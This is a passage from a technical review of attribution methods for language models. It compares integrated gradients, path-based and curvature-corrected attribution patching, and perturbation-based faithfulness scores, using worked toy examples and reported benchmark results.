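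In a second version, Zhang and colleagues learn a separate correction for each attention head from 50 earlier prompts of the same task. They patch 32 heads on each prompt, calculate each head's average error, and add it to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. For factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts, but for names in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the choice of heads to measure biased the correction.

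That choice also limits what the second version can find. On each prompt, it patches the heads with the highest gradient estimates, and for factual completion it measured only 13% to 18% of all heads. A head that stays in a flat region on every prompt would never be patched, so its estimate would remain near zero however many prompts the researchers used.

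## Whether averaged gradients or curvature can do the same work

Integrated gradients average the gradient over many points between a reference input and the actual input, while curvature methods add the second derivative at the actual input. In most of the flat regions described so far, averaging recovers the change that a single gradient misses, but curvature at the actual input recovers little of it.

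### Averaging gradients along a path

Let *x* be the actual input and *x*′ the reference input, which the literature on this method usually calls the baseline. The score of coordinate *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's coordinates. The scores of all the tokens add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. This follows from the same identity that relates a finite difference to the average gradient. In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over a limited number of points.

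The capped sum, min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), shows the advantage of averaging gradients. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each input therefore scores 0.5, as it does with DeepLIFT, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, introduced the method after finding saturation throughout an image classifier. They scaled 30 random images from zero to their original brightness. For most images, the classifier's score had levelled off by about a fifth of the original brightness. The scores before the final softmax and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

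They found similar behavior in a language model built on an LSTM, a recurrent design older than the transformer. For 20 passages, they scaled the embeddings of the first ten words together and recorded the probability of the next word. In all but one passage, the probability started near zero, varied at intermediate scales and flattened near full scale. The table shows their scores for "the shareholders claimed more", after which the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307.

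| Word | Integrated gradients | Gradient at the actual input |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.5322, close to the probability, and attribute most of it to "more". The ordinary gradient gives "more" a slightly negative score. The final softmax can't be causing the tiny gradients here, because it responds most to a change in the logit when the probability is near 0.5. In a second example, the model had to predict the second occurrence of the word fragment "ual". Integrated gradients ranked the first occurrence highest, while the ordinary gradient ranked "after" above it.

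These examples show that the two methods can disagree sharply in a real language model. They are weaker evidence that integrated gradients are right, because Sundararajan and colleagues judged the word scores by whether they made sense in English. Masking "more" and measuring the probability of "than" would have tested this more directly.

### The flat-path example

Pramanik and colleagues argue that integrated gradients can fail in the same way as ordinary gradients. In their toy network, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2), they use (−1, −1) as the reference and (0, 0) as the input. Along the straight line between these points, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2, so the unit stays off. Every gradient on the path is therefore zero, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ both receive a score of zero.

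However, the output is 0 at both ends, so completeness requires the scores to add up to zero. Opposite scores, such as 5 and −5, would also satisfy this requirement, but nothing in the network would justify them, because changing either input alone between −1 and 0 leaves the output at 0. For this comparison, zero is the correct score for each input.

With (2.1, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients give *x*₁ its contribution of −0.1. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that the method can assign nonzero scores when the path crosses the point where the unit switches on. Their example therefore shows that the choice of reference matters, but not that integrated gradients miscalculate the contribution for a given reference.

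In a better counterexample, one input suppresses another. Consider ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − 0.5), with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input. The two inputs are equal all along the path, so the sum inside the ReLU stays at −0.5 and both inputs get integrated-gradients scores of zero. But setting only *x*₁ to 0 raises the output to 0.5. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both ends, but no point on the path has *x*₂ present and *x*₁ absent. Integrated gradients can miss an input's separate effect whenever several inputs change together along the path.

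### Why autoregressive models lack a natural baseline

An autoregressive language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, has no obvious way to represent a missing token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model has not learned to interpret zero embeddings or padding tokens. If the reference input is made of these, the model's output there may be an odd response to unfamiliar input.

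A zero embedding causes a further problem in models that normalize the length of each block's input. Halving an embedding doesn't change its direction, so the first block receives the same input except for the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Much of the effect of removing the token therefore probably occurs near the zero end of the path, where evenly spaced gradients may sample it poorly.

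Madsen and colleagues avoid the problem by training a different kind of model, a diffusion language model called Steerling-8B. It learns to reconstruct text in which a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens. Masks appear at every position during training, so the mask's embedding becomes a learned representation of missing information. They use this embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients.

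They also say that the path from mask to token runs through states the model saw in training. This is true of the two ends but doubtful for the points in between, because during training each position contains either a mask or a real token, never a mixture of the two embeddings. Training on masks makes the reference meaningful, but it doesn't make every gradient along the path equally meaningful.

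For an autoregressive model, the reference can be a second real prompt, such as one with the names swapped, so that both ends of the path are ordinary text. The scores then explain why the model's output differs between the two prompts, which is a narrower question than what each token contributed overall.

### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

Even with a good reference, much of a straight path can lie in flat regions. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in EAP-IG, which scores connections inside a model by averaging gradients. For one connection in GPT-2 on the name task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Of five evenly spaced points, only those at 40% and 60% fell clearly inside the steep part.

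Where the output doesn't change along the path, near-zero gradients are correct, because that stretch should contribute nothing to the total. But too few of the points may land where the output does change. Noise may also be a problem. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the paths for image classifiers into saturated and unsaturated parts and found that gradients from the saturated part were noisier and often dominated the final scores. This is compatible with completeness, since large positive and negative scores for different pixels can cancel in the total.

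EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the original activation. Each step moves one unit in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the reference activation. EAP-GP usually takes five steps. *IG2* (2024) earlier used this kind of path, called GradPath, to score input features.

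The table gives the results on GPT-2 small when each method kept 2.5% of the connections. The score measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains. A model whose connections all carry activations from the reference prompt scores 0%.

| Method | Names | Predicting a later year | Time for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 seconds |
| Straight path | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 seconds |
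| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 seconds |

EAP-GP's advantage was large on the name task but small on the year task and on a test of gender bias, where it scored 92.7% and the straight path 90.8%. The choice of path can therefore matter in a transformer, but these results are for whole circuits and don't measure how many individual connections changed from false negatives to high scores.

The new path also loses completeness. EAP-GP averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the original and reference activations, whereas a true path integral would multiply each gradient by the small step taken at that point. Its update rule doesn't ensure that five unit steps end at the reference activation. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, whereas adding points to an ordinary integral should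 make it more accurate. EAP-GP is therefore better understood as a useful way to rank connections than as a closer estimate of each one's effect.

### What curvature at the original point can reveal

The argument for curvature starts from Taylor's theorem. For a twice-differentiable target score and a step *d*,

*f*(*x* + *d*) = *f*(*x*) + ∇*f*(*x*) · *d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*H*(ξ)*d*

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and ξ is some point between *x* and *x* + *d*. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that when the gradient is zero, curvature accounts for the entire change. This is correct for the curvature at ξ, but nobody knows where ξ is in advance. HETA calculates the Hessian at *x* instead.

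In their own toy ReLU network, the gradient and Hessian are both zero at (0, 0). A function that is 0 everywhere has the same derivatives there, so no derivative at that point can distinguish a unit that is about to switch on from one that never will. This form of Taylor's theorem also does not apply to the step to (2.1, 0), because the ReLU has no derivative at the point where it switches on.

Softplus is smooth, so the theorem does apply. Going from *z* = −5 to *z* = 0 raises its output by 0.686. The slope at −5 is 0.0067, which predicts a rise of 0.033. The second derivative there is 0.0066, and adding half of it times the squared step increases the prediction to 0.117, which still misses more than four fifths of the change. An exact prediction would require replacing the second derivative at −5 with its value at about *z* = −2.84, which is eight times as large. From *z* = −10 to *z* =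 0, slope and curvature together predict a rise of 0.003, while the actual rise is 0.693.

The next table makes the same comparison for the other flat regions. The last column shows the average of ten gradients, one from the midpoint of each tenth of the step.

| Step | Actual change | Slope | Slope and curvature | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive ReLU, from (0, 0) to (2.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
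| Softplus, from −5 to 0 | 0.686 | 0.033 | 0.117 | 0.684 |
| Attention weight, from 0.999 to 0.5 | −0.499 | −0.007 | −0.031 | −0.499 |
| Capped sum, from (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Two cancelling paths, *a* − tanh(*a*), from 0 to 2 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |

Ten gradients are enough in every case except the inactive ReLU, which switches on 95.2% of the way along the step, just past the last sampled point at 95%. Twenty gradients would give 0.105. Running the network once at (2.1, 0) gives the right answer.

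Curvature reveals influence at a smooth peak, where the slope is zero but the score falls on both sides. It can also reveal an interaction between inputs. The product *x*₁*x*₂ has zero gradient at (0, 0), but its mixed second derivative is 1, so the Hessian correctly predicts the effect of changing both inputs. People don't usually call either case saturation.

### The Hessian term in HETA

HETA's curvature score reflects how strongly the surface bends in arbitrary directions around the input. For each token, the method draws several random vectors whose coordinates are 1 or −1 on that token's embedding and 0 elsewhere. It multiplies the Hessian by each vector, keeps the coordinates that belong to the same token, sums their absolute values, and averages the results over the vectors. The score does not estimate the second-order term in Taylor's theorem, because it includes no step size, chosen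 replacement for the token, or sign.

Restricting the calculation to a single token's coordinates also leaves out interactions between tokens. The theoretical appendix defines the sensitivity as a sum over every entry in the token's rows of the Hessian, which would include those interactions. For numerical stability, Pramanik and colleagues optionally substitute a Gauss–Newton or Fisher approximation. These approximations use only first derivatives of the model's logits, so they vanish too if a tiny change in the token doesn't affect the logits.

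The complete HETA score for token *i* is

*M*ᵢ · (β*S*ᵢ + γ*K*ᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is the curvature score and *K*ᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. *M*ᵢ traces the flow of attention and values from the token to the prediction, and β and γ are both 0.5 by default. *K*ᵢ comes from masking the token, which is a finite change. In a flat region, this part of the method can detect influence that the Hessian misses, although a small *M*ᵢ can still suppress it. HETA's benchmark scores, covered in a later section, therefore don't by themselves show that curvature solves the problem.

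Pramanik and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error of a gradient-only estimate, based on the smallest curvature in any direction. The bound holds only if the curvature has the same sign everywhere. If a function curves upwards along one axis and equally sharply downwards along another, moving equally along both gives a second-order error of zero.

### Correcting attribution patching with curvature

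A more precise use of curvature follows the actual replacement. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang consider an activation *a* and its reference value *a* + *d*. The error of attribution patching splits into

error = ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd* + remainder

with the Hessian evaluated at *a*. If the Hessian changes by at most *L* per unit of distance along the step, the remainder is no larger than *L*‖*d*‖³/6. A program can calculate *Hd* without constructing the whole matrix, by differentiating the slope along *d* in one additional backward pass.

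Zhang and Wang use the quadratic term in three ways. The first is a reliability score,

*R* = |*d*ᵀ*Hd*| / (2 · |estimated effect|)

which compares the curvature correction with the estimate itself. A value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The second is a one-step correction, which adds ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd* to the estimate. The third divides the replacement into *K* equal sub-steps, calculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each one, and adds up the results. The bound on the remainder then falls by a factor of *K*².

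*R* can correctly flag a gradient as unreliable even when the one-step correction is inaccurate. For a softplus step from −5 to 0, *R* is 2.5, but the corrected estimate is only 0.117, while the actual change is 0.686. Five sub-steps give 0.646 because they include derivatives from the steeper part of the curve. For an inactive ReLU, the numerator and denominator of *R* are both zero. Zhang and Wang set *R* to infinity in such cases, which flags irrelevant components along with influential ones.

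On Pythia-410M, the score was checked against 3,600 measured effects of heads and neurons. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. The score was much more accurate for the three quarters of components with the largest effects. This is encouraging for finding false negatives, because their true effects are large by definition.

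They then tested the corrections on attention-head outputs, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They swapped a name in the name task and replaced the token at position 3 with a random one in the factual and year tasks. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Integrated gradients here use ten points along a separate path for each head.

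| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

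Five sub-steps removed more than four fifths of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama, but less than a tenth on factual recall in Llama. On names in Pythia-410M, a single curvature correction more than doubled the error because the replacement was too large for the curvature at its starting point to be reliable.

Five sub-steps require as many backward passes as ten ordinary gradients. With the same number of backward passes, the multi-step correction was statistically tied with integrated gradients in seven of nine comparisons and better in two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking derivatives at several points, and adding curvature at those points makes only a modest difference.

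The large errors on factual recall are harder to interpret. For a single head, integrated gradients should converge on the exact patching effect as the number of points increases, as Zhang and Wang note. Yet the error on facts in Gemma-2-2B was 40.57% with ten points, and the error on names in Pythia-410M rose from 17.26% with ten points to 18.47% with 35. Ten points could miss a very sharp transition, but that explanation is less likely when 35 give no improvement. Some of the remaining error may come from a mismatch between the calculated and measured quantities, so these figures should not count as a measure of how much influence derivatives inevitably miss.

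The one-step correction partly fixed a false negative for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11), which helps to detect repeated names. Averaged over 50 prompts, the head's measured effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The gradient estimate from attribution patching was far too low at 0.174, though not zero, and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, with a reliability score of 1.32.

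Such changes in rank were unusual. Across all heads, the correction changed the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.568 to 0.567 for names in GPT-2 and from 0.719 to 0.734 for facts in Gemma-2-2B. It mostly improves the sizes of the estimates and the order of a few heads near a cutoff. In GPT-2, it recovered one head missing from the estimated top 20, which raised the overlap with the measured top 20 from 95% to 100%.

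### Local saturation and the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. This need not conflict with the finding by Kramár and colleagues that saturated softmaxes cause many false negatives, because those false negatives were mainly queries and keys. Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads, which come after the head's own softmax, so any error they found had to arise later in the network.

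Later softmaxes are part of that downstream network. A change in one head's output alters the queries and keys of heads in later layers, whose attention may be saturated. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, GIM, which alters the backward pass through every attention softmax, reduced the error for head outputs from 4.4% to 2.6%, while the one-step curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. These results suggest that softmaxes cause only part of the downstream error. In the main experiments, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. This is less surprising given that its designers wanted to capture joint effects, not the effect of one head alone.

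The evidence on neurons is more difficult to reconcile with the conclusion. Let *z* be the input to a neuron's activation function φ, and *a* = φ(*z*) its output. By the chain rule,

d²*f*/d*z*² = φ″(*z*) · ∂*f*/∂*a* + φ′(*z*)² · ∂²*f*/∂*a*²

The first term comes from the neuron's own curvature, φ″(*z*), multiplied by the downstream slope, and the second comes from downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the total and φ″(*z*), and the total was 2 to 66 times as large. Since the downstream slope differs in size and sign between neurons, the correlation would probably be weak even if the first term dominated.

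Their other measurements, in Pythia-410M, allow a more direct comparison. Attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it. Both patches give the later layers the same new value, so they have the same true effect and differ only in whether the gradient passes through the neuron's own activation function. Most of the error for these neurons therefore came from that function, not from later layers. The downstream explanation fits head outputs and the softmax explanation fits queries and keys, so the best correction depends on where the analyst patches.

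### When the finite change is necessary

Derivatives at several points are most useful when an analyst has a definite reference and many components to score. EAP-IG moves all the activations together, so the computation it needs depends on the number of points on the path, not the number of connections. When the method preserves completeness, the scores should sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. The analyst can check this and add points if the values disagree.

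Averaged gradients lose their advantage for a single component. Averaging ten gradients along one head's own path takes ten forward and ten backward passes, but only approximates the effect that activation patching measures exactly in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimated that averaged gradients for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching would have needed a tenth as many forward passes and no backward passes.

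Curvature saves time only if one calculation covers many components. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction of all components takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. But multiplying the Hessian by the changes in all the components at once introduces terms for pairs of components that change together. Removing these terms requires a separate calculation for each component, which takes longer than patching it.

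Derivatives could be worth computing for sparse autoencoder features, where exact patching takes the most computation, according to Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers and found that plain attribution patching already had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the measured effects. The curvature correction reduced attribution patching's small average error by more than 80%. On this task, at least, few important features can have been in flat regions, where gradients would miss them.

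A finite change is necessary when the response is exactly flat and then jumps within a narrow interval. Janiak and colleagues found sharp boundaries between stable regions that may be an example, since evenly spaced gradients may fall on either side of the jump and miss it. A finite change is also necessary to measure the effect of one token with the rest of the prompt intact, because a path that changes all the tokens together can miss suppression. It is safer when only the two ends of the path are real text. An embedding halfway between "store" and "park" is not a word, and a steep gradient there may have little to do with how the model processes either one.

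## What a change in output shows, and how attribution methods are scored

The claim's fourth premise is that the change in output after a perturbation measures how much a token or component influenced the original prediction. This can fail if the changed input is unlike anything in the model's training data, or if someone picked the perturbation because it had a large effect. Both problems also affect the scores used to rank attribution methods, since most of these scores are also computed by perturbing the input.

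### Unfamiliar inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a simple example with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The measured effect is the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask. The sentiment data never included a mask on its own, so the output for the mask depends largely on factors such as the random seed used in training. The measured effect of the word "wonderful" could therefore differ between two models that had learned the same thing about it.

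Hooker and colleagues argued that unfamiliar inputs make it hard to tell whether performance falls because information is missing or because the input looks strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the token changed the output. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the output for an unfamiliar input may reflect something else. A response to such an input is therefore good evidence of potential effect but weak evidence of contribution.

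Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the input of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, by removing tokens at random and measuring how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. For BERT on film reviews, zeroing the embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask did. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the model, but this is doubtful for plausible words, because they can form ordinary text that supports a different label.

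Their remedy is to add a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on complete inputs by only 0.7 points on average, and raised it on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the most influential tokens that a random search could find lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but the retrained model's by only 32. This suggests that much of the ordinary model's drop came from unfamiliar input. However, the retrained model may also rely on different words, so the comparison can't correct an explanation of the ordinary model.

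### Keeping the changed input familiar

Small, bounded noise keeps an embedding close to that of a real token. But in GPT-2 small, it took a large step to leave the flat regions, so noise this small may not reveal anything.

Replacements can also be realistic. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) consider a prompt that describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, FL, and leaves the model to list his interests. Changing only "Palm" would probably produce a city that does not exist in Florida. They recommend replacing a city with another city, and changing closely related items together, such as the city and state or the name and pronoun. Replacing "Palm Coast, FL" with "Seattle, WA" leaves a natural sentence, but the result measures the effect of one location relative to the other, not the location's total contribution.

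Activation patching uses values that the model computed, but the combination of old and new activations can still be one the model would not normally produce. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the activations at the adjective and verb in sentences about films. At two layers, this moved the output about 20% further than replacing the entire sentence did. This overshoot occurred in only one of the seven models they tested this way.

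A control perturbation of equal size in a random direction tests whether the size of the disturbance explains the response. If the control has the same effect, the response is not specific to the chosen direction. If it has a smaller effect, as in some of the experiments on GPT-2, the model is more sensitive to the chosen direction, but this does not show that the model used that direction when processing the original prompt.

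### Perturbations chosen because they work

A direction can produce a large response just because someone chose it to do so. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, starts from pairs of prompts with different answers. It copies the part of an activation that lies along one direction from the first prompt's run into the second's, and trains the direction so that the model gives the first prompt's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated why copying only this part often changes the output more than copying the whole activation, which includes it.

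Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and *w* the gradient of the target score. To a first approximation,

effect of copying the whole activation = *w* · Δ

effect of copying the part along a unit vector *d* = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

The effects along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the total effect. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the others together move the output in the opposite direction.

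In their two-dimensional example, Δ is (1, 0) and *w* is (1, 1), so copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* raises it by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular part lowers it by 0.207. The first partial copy has a larger effect than the full copy because it moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two prompts do not differ. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying the part along the halfway direction still raises the score by 0.5.

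Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first examined the final activation at the last position, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the prompt. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, their search found at least one direction with a larger effect than replacing the prompt. The trained direction had a larger effect in 1,096 of these. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of replacing the prompt, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead of maximizing the effect, the result was typically within about 3% of the target.

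In six smaller models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the trained direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

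Much of the excess came from attention. A position that a head almost ignores gains weight only if its attention score rises a lot. Copying a real activation may not change anything the head uses to calculate this score, so the weight stays low, whereas a trained direction can add exactly what the head responds to. In one film review, copying the activation of a verb in Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while copying only the part along the trained direction had 86%. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed nearly all of the difference.

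This is a true case of saturation, but the perturbation activates a path that contributed little to either original prediction. Makelov and colleagues call some such effects an illusion, while Wu and colleagues argue that they can be evidence of real but normally dormant structure. Comparing a part with the whole distinguishes what the model does on the two prompts from what a chosen intervention can make it do, but it does not settle the dispute.

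The same problem arises without training if someone tries thousands of replacements for a token and reports only the largest response. Testing the selected change on new prompts doesn't necessarily solve it. The search found trained directions with a larger effect than replacing the prompt in 224 cases, and in 223 of them the effect was still larger on new prompts about facts such as a city's language. Choosing a direction without reference to its effect is safer. Across most of the tasks, directions based on the average difference between two classes of prompts had 0.88 times the total effect of copying whole activations, and average gradients had 0.93 times. But directions halfway between those two had 2.11 times the effect of copying whole activations.

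Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation alongside the effect of any learned part of it, and repeating the measurement with attention frozen. If the learned part has the larger effect, the excess is not additional evidence that the model uses that location. A small effect from the whole activation does not prove that the location is irrelevant, because other positions may supply the same information. Their comparison allows for one additional part of the sentence, but would miss an effect that requires three or more parts of the sentence to change together.

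### Removing and restoring tokens

Attribution methods often disagree, so researchers need a way to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The usual solution is to score each method's faithfulness by removing the tokens it ranks highest.

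Let *p* be the probability that a model gives to its original answer, and *R* the set of highest-ranked tokens. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses two standard scores:

comprehensiveness = *p*(all tokens) − *p*(all tokens except *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(all tokens) − *p*(only *R*)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing important tokens should lower the probability, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens should preserve it. Researchers usually average each score over several sizes of *R*, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

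The deletion curve removes tokens from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plots the remaining probability. A small area under the curve indicates a good ranking. The insertion curve restores the tokens in the same order, so a large area is good. *RISE* (2018) introduced both curves for image classifiers, along with an attribution method of the same name. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply them to models that answer questions about images. At each step, they calculate the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its original response.

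Suppose a classifier gives "A great and wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing either adjective alone lowers this by 0.05, and removing both lowers it by 0.40. Removing "film" lowers it by another 0.06, whichever other words are removed, and removing "A" or "and" has no effect.

Masking one word at a time would rank "film" first, followed by "great" and "wonderful". Suppose another method ranks both adjectives above "film". Removing the words in that order gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.50, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.44. If we join these points with straight lines and scale the horizontal axis from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.58. The table compares the two rankings, using the top two words for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

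| Score | Adjectives first | "Film" first |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The adjectives are redundant, so only removing both causes a large drop. For sufficiency, keeping one adjective works almost as well as keeping both, so the top pair can include "film". The best ranking differs between the two scores because one measures the effect of removing the top-ranked words and the other measures the effect of keeping only those words.

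### Soft versions of the scores

Removing whole tokens ignores differences in importance among the selected tokens and can produce unfamiliar text. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead set random coordinates of each embedding to zero. For soft normalized sufficiency (Soft-NS), the probability of keeping a coordinate equals the token's attribution score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For soft normalized comprehensiveness (Soft-NC), the score is the probability of removing it. If *D* is the resulting fall in the answer's probability, or zero if the probability rises, then

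Soft-NC = *D*(important parts removed) / *D*(everything removed)

Soft-NS = 1 − *D*(important parts kept) / *D*(everything removed)

Higher values are better for both.

Zhao and Aletras tested how often each score rates a real attribution above a random one, using five attribution methods and four text-classification datasets. Soft-NC did so 53% of the time and Soft-NS 46%, compared with 39% and 35% for the versions that remove whole tokens. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the low figures could mean that the scores are poor, the attributions are poor, or both.

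Researchers have adapted the scores to next-token language models by zeroing whole embeddings at random and measuring the change in the entire next-token distribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these scores depend on the average size of the attributions. In the film example, a method that gives every word a score of 0.5 and one that gives every word 0.9 are both useless. If the evaluation zeroes whole words and uses the probability of "positive", their average results are as follows.

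| Score given to every word | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Both methods give every word the same score, but the one with the larger constant scores better on both measures because it keeps more words in the Soft-NS test and removes more in the Soft-NC test. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average score. They then repeat the comparison for a range of averages. With this correction, the two constant methods get identical results.

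Huang and Chan also calculate the scores in two ways, either letting attention weights change with the perturbation or freezing them at their original values. The frozen version mainly tests the information that tokens pass through their value vectors. It would miss influence that depends on a token's key, including influence that the gradient misses when attention is saturated. The unfrozen version can detect that influence, but it also counts paths that open only after the perturbation.

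### Whether the scores favor perturbation methods

All these scores perturb the input, so they may favor attribution methods that perturb it in a similar way. For example, if a method and its evaluation both replace tokens with zeros, the model's unusual response to zeros can make a token look important in both. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary text.

Hase and colleagues use a search method that optimizes the score directly. It starts with random sets of tokens and keeps any exchange that improves comprehensiveness or sufficiency. With a limit of about 1,000 runs per explanation on the yes-or-no questions, it reached a comprehensiveness of 73 points, compared with 56 for random search, 52 for LIME and 17 for integrated gradients. The method is useful for finding the tokens whose joint removal has the largest effect. But like a trained direction,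 the set it finds is a perturbation chosen because it works, so its score is not independent evidence of what the model relied on.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that for image classifiers, concentrated attributions tend to do well on deletion tests and spread-out ones on insertion tests. It favors deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. One method can therefore beat another on one test and lose to it on the other, even if both describe the original prediction equally well.

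Adding more scores of the same type does not solve the problem. Pramanik and colleagues added five, including the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, and say the protocols were designed independently of HETA. HETA ranked first on all five, but each score still involves perturbing the tokens, and HETA itself includes a masking term.

The objection has limits. In the film example, masking single words gave the worse deletion curve because the evaluation removed several words together, so using perturbation does not guarantee a high score. The objection is also irrelevant when the analyst wants to know the effect of removal itself, as when deciding which sentences can safely be cut from a prompt. It matters when researchers treat a high deletion score as proof that a method has found what the model used on the original text.

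### Evaluations with known answers

An independent test needs a case where researchers know in advance what a good attribution should find. They can plant a shortcut by adding a rare word to every training example with a particular label, or hide a single relevant fact in a long text. If a model can't answer without that fact, a useful attribution should rank it highly.

These tests establish where the evidence is, but not necessarily what the model used. The model may not have used the rare word, or may have learned the hidden fact in training. Checking this usually means removing the word or fact, so the evaluation again relies on perturbation. Pramanik and colleagues avoid scoring by deletion by using 2,000 items with evidence marked by GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the text those models mark as relevant may not be what the tested model used.

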